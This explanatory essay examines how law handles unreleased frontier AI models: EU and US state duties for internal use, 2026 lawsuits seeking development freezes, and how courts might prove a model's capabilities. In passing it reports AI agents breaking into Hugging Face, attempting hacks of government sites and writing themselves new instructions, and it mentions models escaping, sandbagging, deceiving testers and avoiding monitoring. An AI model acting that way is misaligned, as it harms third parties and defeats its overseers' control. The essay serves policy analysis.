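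A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that intelligence analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, looking for proof that Iraq had no weapons instead of proof that it had them. Once analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, they could take an empty building as a sign of good concealment.

Part of the mistake was treating obstruction as stronger evidence of weapons than it was. Suppose 90% of governments with secret weapons would obstruct inspectors, but so would 60% of governments without them, because they have other secrets or want their enemies to stay afraid. Obstruction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises a 50% estimate that a government has secret weapons to only 60%. AI companies also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, and one with unremarkable models might have removed nearly as much from METR's report as Anthropic did.

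Iraq partly supports the objection that AI developers can't prove a negative, since its government looked guilty whatever it did. But the most harmful decision in 2003 was to go to war while inspectors were still at work. Requiring Iraq to accept more inspections would have done far less harm if the suspicion was wrong. Isolating and monitoring an undeployed model are similarly limited responses. A law could also make it an offence to refuse inspectors access to a model, which would punish concealment without treating the refusal as proof of what the model can do.

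## What AI laws require before a model is released

Most duties in AI law begin when a developer releases a model, but a few begin earlier. The main laws with earlier duties are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which METR (2026) compared in a guide for people working at AI companies. Training compute helps determine which models each of the four laws covers.

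To see how far these laws reach, suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and never releases it. The company's 2,000 employees use the model to write code and run experiments. Most of them work in San Francisco, and the rest work in New York, Chicago and Dublin.

### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

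The European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act, can establish that a model has high-impact capabilities without testing it. Article 51 lets it presume so if the model's training took more than 10^25 operations. This presumption is rebuttable, so once the Commission shows that the provider used that much compute, the provider has to explain why its model is an exception.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs, so they usually know before they start whether they will pass the threshold. If the example company's run lasted 87 days at a steady rate, it would pass the threshold on the third day.

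The provider can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks. The natural evidence would be that it does much worse than the leading models on a wide range of tests. That might work for an inefficiently trained model just above the 10^25 threshold. It would be much harder for a model trained with 30 times that much compute, and the Commission would have good reason to ask how hard the company had tried to elicit the model's best performance. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

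A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, although withdrawal would have little effect on a model that was never on sale.

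### Research and internal use in Europe

It isn't settled whether any of this applies to the example model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering pretraining and post-training, but only until the first deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the exemption would cover the company while it was building the model, but not necessarily once 2,000 people were using it for their work.

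The argument that the Act covers internal use depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system is a finished tool built around a model, such as a coding assistant. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the EU. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also treats systemic-risk models as ineligible for the exemption. On this reading, the Act covers the example model as soon as the Dublin office starts using a coding assistant built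 on it.

The opposing argument is that a recital can help interpret a law but can't create a duty that the law's articles leave out. Apollo Research points out that Article 2(1)(a) mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service. To place a model on the market, a company has to supply it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. If only a company's own staff use its model, the company arguably hasn't supplied it to anyone.

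The company has the better argument if its staff use the model only for research, and its argument is stronger still if none of them are in the EU. The Commission's position is stronger if the Dublin staff use the model to run a service that the company sells in Europe. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some use in internal processes. A cautious company might keep its strongest model away from its European staff, which would weaken the case for applying the Act without making the model any less dangerous.

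### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to show in some other way that it complies.

Under the Code, a company must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and at least one level must be above the model's current abilities so that the company always has a higher threshold to measure against. Testers have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, guard against models that deceive them and match the skill of likely attackers. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before its release. Where security allows, they may need its activations, its written reasoning and a helpful-only version, which are much the same things they need to recognize sandbagging.

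Some of the Code's duties apply during development. A company must test a model at chosen points and may continue developing or using it only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR (2025) includes these test points, along with safety margins, in a template for company frameworks. The Code also requires the company to protect the model's weights against insiders and outside criminals, and against the model copying itself out. If someone steals the weights, the company has five days to tell the AI Office.

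The Code's rules on elicitation are the most detailed in any of the four regimes, but the Code can't extend the Act's scope. If the Act doesn't cover an internal model, the Code's rules for that model are only voluntary commitments. The full report on a model's capabilities and risks is due before the company places the model on the EU market, so it may never be due for a model that is never placed on that market.

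### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The example company meets both conditions as soon as it starts training.

*California SB 53* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The example company therefore never has to publish a report on its model. A model withheld from the public can still count as deployed, as Mythos Preview probably did once Anthropic's partners could use it for their own security work.

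A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and tests capability thresholds and how it reviews a model's risks before using the model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the protection of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as deploying it, so the definition covers even a stored model that nobody runs.

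Every three months, the company has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers amended the bill to remove internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

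The phrase "any assessment" gives the company a lot of discretion. The law requires a framework that describes how the company assesses internal risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how much effort to put into elicitation. A company that tests its model briefly and finds nothing can send a short, truthful summary that reveals almost nothing about the model. The company can also choose another "reasonable" schedule instead of the quarterly one.

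The incident-reporting rules have a worse gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the example model, the company might not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt, which would be too late for the state to warn the likely victims.

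Employees may be the only people who could tell the state that a company's summary is misleading. SB 53 protects employees who report that they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other engineers don't get that protection, although other California law protects them if they report that the company has broken the law. This limit is awkward for an undeployed model because those engineers may know more about what it can do than the risk team does.

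### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* describes how New York amended the law within a few months, in a change signed in March 2026, to bring it close to California's. The amendment removed the prohibition, which had applied only to deployment.

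The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would probably cover the example company's model because the company has staff there. The company would have to describe its safety practices "in detail" and send internal-use summaries at least every three months, unless the state agreed to a less frequent schedule. Before developing or operating the model in the state, it would also have to file a statement disclosing its owners, addresses and contacts, but not the model's capabilities. The state office in charge can also adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. This power matters more, because the office could use it to ask how the company elicited its test results.

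Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits of these companies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. Parts of the law start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the annual audits aren't due until 2028. The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no delayed date for the duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments, so that duty appears to start a year before the framework that would explain how to make those assessments.

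The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and her payment can't depend on what she finds. The company has to show her everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can make her work on its premises and can restrict her notes. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of her report.

METR describes this as a procedural audit, because the auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, not whether its models are safe. If the example company's framework promises hacking tests every three months and it ran only two in 2028, the auditor should report that. If the company ran all four with far too small an elicitation budget, it could still pass, unless its framework had promised a larger one. Even so, the audit would make it harder for a company to publish a strict policy and ignore it for models that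 outsiders can't see.

### The example under all four laws

The table gives the position from 2028, when all the Illinois duties will apply, assuming that none of the laws changes before then.

| Question | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law reach the example model? | Unsettled | Yes | Probably, through the New York office | Yes |
| What triggers it? | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations, and placing the model on the market | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same as California, plus a link to the state | The same as California |
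| What must the company produce? | Test results, a risk assessment and incident reports | A framework, summaries of internal-use assessments and incident reports | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same as California, plus an annual audit |
| Who sees it? | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public | The public sees the framework, and the Office of Emergency Services sees the rest | The public sees the framework, and the Department of Financial Services sees the rest | The public sees the framework and a redacted audit, and state officials see the rest |
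| What is the largest fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Three percent of the example company's turnover is $60 million, so Europe's fine is by far the largest, but its authority to impose that fine is the least certain. The state laws clearly apply to the model but give officials weaker powers. None lets an official test the model or order the company to stop using it because it is dangerous. State attorneys general can sue over violations, and only they can seek the main fines.

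The company could probably write one report for several regulators. Maheshwari and colleagues designed their guide to meet the European, Californian and New York requirements together, and Illinois uses much the same wording as California. They organise the evidence around two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses it. For each, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity. For a coding agent, scores on hacking tests would be evidence of means, attempts to avoid monitoring would be evidence of motive, and access to the company's servers would be an opportunity.

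Their guide also has a better trigger than the state laws. It calls for a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under a quarterly schedule, staff could use a new model for weeks before it appeared in a summary.

Even a well-timed report may be hard to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders without access to internal models have trouble confirming more than a developer chooses to disclose. It argues, however, that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems too optimistic, because a worrying report could lead to an investigation or delay a share sale. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration.

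### Compute as a legal test

An inspector can estimate training compute without running the model:

operations = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose the company used 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and ran them at 40% of that speed for 87 days. The total is about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the inspector overestimated the speed and the chips ran at only 20%, the total is still 1.5 × 10^26, above both legal thresholds. The inspector still needs honest records of which chips the company used and for how long.

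However, a fixed compute threshold does not account for gains in efficiency. Suleyman said Microsoft had matched an OpenAI model with a quarter of the compute. If another company did the same with the example model, it would need only 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The European presumption would still apply to its model, but none of the three state laws would.

The state laws partly account for post-training, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold. But the laws count all training operations equally, though one used for reinforcement learning may add far more hacking ability than one used for pretraining. They don't count better scaffolding or a larger token budget, since neither involves training.

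The European law handles these errors better. A provider can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below it. The state laws make 10^26 part of the definition of a covered model, so they can't exempt a harmless model above the line or add a dangerous one below it. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition. The department has to consider whether companies can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, so the department may find it hard to recommend anything else.

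Compute is a reasonable way to decide who has to test and report, because including a harmless model mostly just takes up staff time. It would be a poor basis for ordering a company to delete a model, because even the European presumption establishes only that a model is probably among the most advanced, not that it can hack a hospital or help someone make a weapon.

### Whether internal models should have the same duties

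The main argument for applying the full set of duties to internal models is that a model can be stolen, escape or automate research without being released. Rules that apply only at release also give companies a reason to keep their most dangerous model private, since they can then use it heavily and publish nothing about it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues more generally that transparency isn't enough. That point is particularly strong for models the public can't try.

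Opponents can point out that developers train many experimental models and save many checkpoints of each. Reporting fully on every one would take time from the people who run safety tests. Nobody has a good estimate of the cost, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* leaves it out of its analysis. Publishing what an unreleased model can do might also help thieves identify which files to steal. If a company has to meet the same duties whether or not it releases a model, it has one less reason to withhold a risky one from customers.

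Some release duties, such as publishing a list of supported languages or giving customers a way to complain, clearly make no sense for an internal model. The argument about experimental models is a good reason not to regulate every checkpoint, but it is much weaker for a model that 2,000 staff use every day. A company that provides a model to that many staff has the resources to test it properly.

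A sensible rule would apply when a company starts using a substantially stronger model widely or gives it the tools to act on its own. The company would have to test the model with a stated elicitation budget, let outside evaluators repeat the most important tests, and report any theft of the weights within days. It would send the results confidentially to a regulator and publish only a short summary. The rule would not cover a dangerous model that sits unused on a server, so the duties to protect the weights and report their theft should begin during training.

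## Proving an unreleased model's capability in court

None of the state AI laws lets an official order a company to stop developing a model because it is dangerous. In 2026 several state attorneys general and a group of nonprofits asked judges to issue such orders under older laws, mainly those on unfair business practices and public nuisance. They have to prove what unreleased models can do, among other things.

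### The lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, mostly over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval while the case continues. His other requests, listed in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), include keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted industry-wide policies. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

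On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, for allegedly misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

The broadest request came on 12 November, when four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to bar all five from "developing or deploying new AI models" (National Herald, *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*) until the companies prove that humans control the technology (UA.News, *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*). Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a 2023 complaint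 that sought a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products and their development. OpenAI continued to develop them.

Everything in a complaint is an allegation until the other side admits it or a court finds it proved. Some of the events behind these complaints are not really in dispute, because OpenAI itself reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other claims are much more contestable. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the nonprofits' allegation that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", but no court has found that they know this.

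Findings usually come before an order, as they did in New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty, and the state later won a $567 million order to remedy a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The nonprofits want an order against future models before anyone has made findings about existing ones.

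### What it takes to stop a future harm

A preliminary injunction is an order that lasts until a court decides the case. To get one in federal court, a plaintiff must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. This test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the U.S. Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Navy said it had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury, while the groups argued that injuries at sea would mostly go unseen. The Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. It ruled for the Navy because it found that the need for realistic training outweighed any harm the groups had shown.

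The requirement that harm be "likely" is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs worried about an undeployed model. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a model can break into hospital networks. She thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will steal it or that it will escape before trial, and a 50% chance that it would then do irreparable damage. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.5%, so the plaintiff hasn't shown that harm is likely, despite proving the capability convincingly.

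A 4.5% chance of many hospitals losing their computers is alarming, and some judges have thought that courts should require a lower probability when the harm is worse. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine, before any disaster had happened. The majority relied on evidence that serious harm was highly probable, but Justice Ryan, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is severe. The same reasoning justifies precautions against a 10% chance of danger, but it came from one judge in another state, and the nonprofits can't count on a California court adopting it.

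California's test is somewhat more flexible than *Winter*. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can partly make up for a weak showing on the other. The state's unfair competition law also lets her stop a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice, so nobody has to be hurt first.

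The nonprofits say that the unlawful practice is a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, accuses the companies of "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". Courts have long treated explosives stored in a crowded neighbourhood as a public nuisance, even before they go off. Comparing a model on a private server to those explosives helps the nonprofits only if they can show that the model is dangerous where it is, which depends on the company's security as well as on the model.

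The nonprofits also need standing, the right to bring the case. A private plaintiff under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from the companies' models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The U.S. Supreme Court was much stricter in 2024, when it wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The nonprofits therefore had good reason to choose a state court. Even there, the companies can argue that the groups spent their resources on problems with released products and so lack standing to stop unreleased ones.

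Causation has to be proved against each company separately. The Hugging Face incident provides a lot of evidence about OpenAI's agents and very little about Meta's. If the feared harm is theft of the model's weights, the company can also argue that the thief caused it. That argument is weak if the theft was foreseeable and the company protected the weights badly.

Uthmeier argues that Florida's consumer protection law only requires the state to show a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately proving irreparable harm (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). If the court agrees, he has an easier test to meet. But an injunction under that law is "effective throughout the state" (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*), and OpenAI is based in California. It is also hard to see how a law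 about deceiving consumers would reach a model that no consumer in Florida can use. Uthmeier's public nuisance claim might be a better route, though he would still have to connect an unreleased model to harm in Florida.

### Circumstantial evidence and standards of proof

American courts let a plaintiff prove a fact with circumstantial evidence alone, so the plaintiff doesn't need a witness who saw the model do the dangerous thing. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that circumstantial evidence can even be more persuasive than direct evidence. Suppose a company's records show that in May its security team stopped paying outside experts to look for browser flaws and increased its use of an internal model tenfold, and that the team has since repaired twice as many flaws. A judge could reasonably infer that the model finds browser flaws, even without a document that records this. The company could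 offer another explanation, such as a new employee who is very good at the work.

How strong the inference must be depends on the standard of proof. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a fact is more likely than not to be true. Some claims, such as fraud in many states, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach official percentages to the two higher standards.

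The standard of proof is looser in practice when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary order. She has to show only that she will probably be able to prove her case later, and federal judges often consider written statements and second-hand reports that they would exclude at trial. This matters for undeployed models because the plaintiff usually has to ask for the order before she has seen the company's records.

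### A company's own words

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. A party's own statement is an exception when the other side uses it against that party. Lawyers call this an admission, even if the speaker wasn't confessing to anything.

The plaintiffs have collected many such statements. Tom's Hardware reports that the Florida motion quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it can make an extremely strong case that humans can keep control of them. The motion also quotes OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, who sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four.

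A judge may admit all these statements and still give them little weight on capability. Amodei's estimate covers the whole future of AI, so it doesn't help her decide what a particular model can do this year. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI had "publicly endorsed" the injunction, but a company can support rules for everyone without agreeing to be the only one that stops. The most useful admissions are specific. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking is strong evidence about Astra and some evidence about an unreleased successor, since a model trained from Astra probably kept most of its skill.

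A general risk warning in a securities filing is weak evidence of what a model can do, even though a company can be liable for misleading investors in the filing. Anthropic's filing for its share sale reportedly warned that AI may pose existential risks. But companies have good legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of, so such a warning is more a protection against liability than an admission. A statement that an internal model had written working attacks on widely used software would be much stronger evidence.

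Admissibility also depends on who made the statement. Federal and Florida courts usually admit an employee's statement against her employer if it concerned her job and she made it while she worked there. California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the company authorised her to speak for it. A post by an ordinary engineer might therefore be admissible against OpenAI in a Florida court but not in a California state court, while Altman's statements would be admissible in both. Statements by unnamed employees, like the ones who told Axios about much stronger internal models, are harder to use because a lawyer can't cross-examine a person whose name she doesn't know. She can still use the article to decide which witnesses and documents to ask for.

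A plaintiff's account of an admission also needs checking against the original. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" that its models hacked other companies and wrote themselves new instructions, as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The evidence of what OpenAI conceded is in the company's own reports, not his summary, and those reports might describe something that happened once in a test.

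### Expert testimony

A judge will need an expert to explain what a test result or a loss value means. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the side calling her shows that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, is based on enough data, and reliably applies reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court listed several factors for judging reliability. Florida's courts also use this approach.

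In an invented case, two experts give opinions about the same shelved model. The first trained the model on 300 solved browser attacks and found that it could then exploit 60 of 100 new flaws, while a weaker model with the same training exploited 14. She concludes that a thief with those examples could use the model to attack browsers. The second knows only that the model has a log-perplexity of 0.70 on its developer's code, and he concludes that it can probably break into hospital networks.

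| *Daubert* factor | The elicitation result | The inference from loss |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, by repeating the training and the test | Partly, but few companies publish comparable values |
| Have other researchers reviewed the method? | Yes, there is published work on fine-tuning as elicitation | Yes for general ability, but not for attacks on hospitals |
| What is the error rate? | About 10 points either way from chance, for these flaws | Unknown |
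| Do standards control how people use it? | Partly, if she recorded her budget and used a control | Hardly any for going from a loss value to a specific skill |
| Do most experts accept it? | Probably, for what the model can do after training | Not for a specific skill |

A judge should admit the first opinion. The training may have taught the model the skill, but that doesn't affect the expert's conclusion, which concerns only what a thief could do.

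A court should probably exclude the second opinion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician's experts blamed his lung cancer partly on industrial chemicals, relying on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too large. The gap between a model's loss value and the conclusion that it could hack a hospital network is at least as large. The expert could keep some of his testimony if he claimed only that the model is probably better at hacking than its predecessors, and had their losses and hacking scores to show a trend.

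California's courts don't follow *Daubert*, but they too exclude speculative expert testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. USC* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that a university's mishandling of a clinical trial had kept it from becoming a world leader. Its expert estimated the lost profits at up to about $1 billion, although the company's best year had brought in roughly $100,000. The California Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that the expert's comparison with much larger rivals was too speculative. The nonprofits' experts would face a similar objection if they predicted what the next generation of models could do by assuming that each company would match the fastest one.

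### Trade secrets and missing evidence

The companies hold the best evidence, and a lawsuit offers ways to get it that the public doesn't have. Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and ask to inspect or test things in the other side's possession. A plaintiff could ask to have an expert test the undeployed model. If the judge agreed, much of the circumstantial evidence would become unnecessary.

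The company would object that its weights, training methods and test results are trade secrets. In California, the company must first show that the information is secret and valuable. The plaintiff must then show that she needs it to prove a specific part of her case, and the judge weighs her need against the harm of disclosure. A common compromise is a protective order that lets only the plaintiff's lawyers and outside experts see the material. The judge could require the experts to examine model weights on the company's premises, using its computers.

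The companies' usual complaint about disclosure is much weaker when a protective order limits who can see the information. xAI, Musk's AI company, called a California law requiring summaries of training data a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, as Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) explains. That law makes the summaries public, whereas under a protective order the only reader is an expert whom a judge can punish for leaking the information.

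If a party loses evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning that it assumes the evidence would have hurt that party. Federal courts allow this for lost electronic data only if the party destroyed the data to keep it from the other side. California lets a judge consider whether a party deliberately suppressed evidence. It also lets the judge distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger, such as a company that offers a one-page summary of its hacking tests but withholds the full records.

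These inferences have limits. A California judge can't hold a company's use of a valid trade-secret privilege against it. Anthropic also didn't destroy anything when it removed evidence from METR's public report, since the full version still exists and a court could order Anthropic to produce it.

The duty to preserve evidence can also conflict with safety. Deleting a shelved model removes the risk of theft, but a company that deletes one once it expects a lawsuit may appear to be hiding something. The company should ask the judge first. The judge could let both sides test the model and then approve the deletion, or order the company to keep one encrypted copy offline.

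### What counts as "more capable"

The plaintiffs' press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, describes a freeze on "increasingly advanced" models. An order to that effect would most naturally forbid each company to develop anything more capable than its current best model. That order would not be clear enough for an injunction, which has to let the company know what it may not do.

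Suppose a company's best model scores 70% on a hacking test and 60% on a biology test, and a new one scores 80% and 50%. With equal weights, both models average 65%. If hacking counts double, the average rises from 67% to 70% and the company has broken the order, but if biology counts double, the average falls from 63% to 60% and it hasn't. A judge can't determine which weights to use from the phrase "more capable" alone.

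To limit a new model's capabilities, a judge could name the dangerous skills, the tests and the elicitation budget in her order, and forbid a meaningful rise in any of those skills. A model that became meaningfully better at hacking would then exceed the limit regardless of its biology score. This would work better than forbidding improvement on any test, which would block almost every new model, including models that are better only at following safety rules. It would also work better than forbidding only models that improve on every test, because the company could get around that order by making its model slightly worse at chemistry.

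Even that order must allow for chance variation in the scores. If each test has 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 70% to 80% runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 22. With 1,000 tasks, the interval is a rise of 6 to 14 points, so the improvement is fairly certain. The number of tasks matters because a federal court needs clear and convincing evidence to hold a company in contempt, and a California court generally needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to punish a violation.

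Choosing the baseline is just as difficult. If "current best" means the best model on sale, a company with a stronger internal model might be in breach on the first day. If it means the best internal model, the companies with the most powerful secret models would get the highest limits, and the plaintiffs might not know what those limits were. The judge would also have to decide whether a company breaks the order when better scaffolding makes an old model more capable without new training.

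The last difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. An order against development would have to use something engineers can measure during training, such as compute or loss, to decide when the company must stop and run the tests. According to UA.News, Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the four nonprofits, thinks a pause must define the work it covers and how anyone will verify compliance, and that this requires government inspections and the power to halt prohibited work.

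### The case for judicial restraint

Those requirements are close to a regulator's duties, which supports the best argument against the nonprofits' request. A judge hears the evidence that the two sides choose to bring, and has no technical staff and no mandate to decide how fast an industry should move. California's legislature recently considered these models and chose reporting duties over a ban. The state's courts may refuse an unfair competition claim if granting it would force them to set complex economic policy or do an agency's work. A freeze on five companies would also leave their rivals free to continue, including Microsoft, which trains large models but isn't a defendant.

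A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California also has to provide security for the losses the other side would suffer if the order turned out to be wrong. An injunction against companies with billions of dollars in monthly revenue could require far more security than four nonprofits can raise.

The nonprofits can reply that courts have always dealt with dangers the legislature didn't foresee. The judges in *Wilsonville* closed a waste site that had government permits. Judges can also turn to a neutral specialist for expertise, as they have done when supervising prisons and schools. Waiting for a better-informed institution means deciding to let development continue, which may be the wrong decision if the harm can't be reversed.

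This reply is a persuasive argument that a court may act, but it doesn't justify a freeze. A judge who is unsure about an undeployed model could order the company to preserve its records, to let a neutral expert test the model, and to give notice before using it more widely. This order would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and it would produce the evidence the plaintiffs now lack. On the public evidence, such an order against OpenAI, which has a documented history of incidents, seems much easier to defend than a freeze on all five companies.

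### Whether lawsuits discourage testing

The companies themselves published much of the evidence in these cases. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the incidents that Uthmeier cites, including the Hugging Face break-in and attempted hacks of U.S. government websites. Uthmeier's office relied on OpenAI's own security disclosures. A company that tests its model thoroughly and publishes the results is much easier to sue than one that has an equally dangerous model but runs a few easy tests and publishes nothing. The first company's lawyers may therefore advise it to test and publish less.

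Under American evidence law, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was at fault, because companies might otherwise avoid fixing dangerous products. That rule may prevent a plaintiff from using some of OpenAI's new controls to prove negligence, but it doesn't cover test results. Some federal courts have recognised a limited privilege for companies' critical reviews of themselves, but California's courts have refused to create one.

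A broad privilege would be a bad solution for undeployed models, because the company's tests may be the only evidence. Under a narrower rule in aviation, people suing for damages after a plane crash can use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators gathered, but not the Board's conclusions. A similar rule could keep a company's confidential risk report out of a damages case while leaving its logs and scores available.

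The other remedy is to reduce what a company gains by not testing its model. Judges could do this by letting a plaintiff's expert test it. Negligence law also helps, since a company can be liable for a danger it should have discovered. Neither fully solves the problem, because a company that has published nothing may never give anyone grounds to sue.
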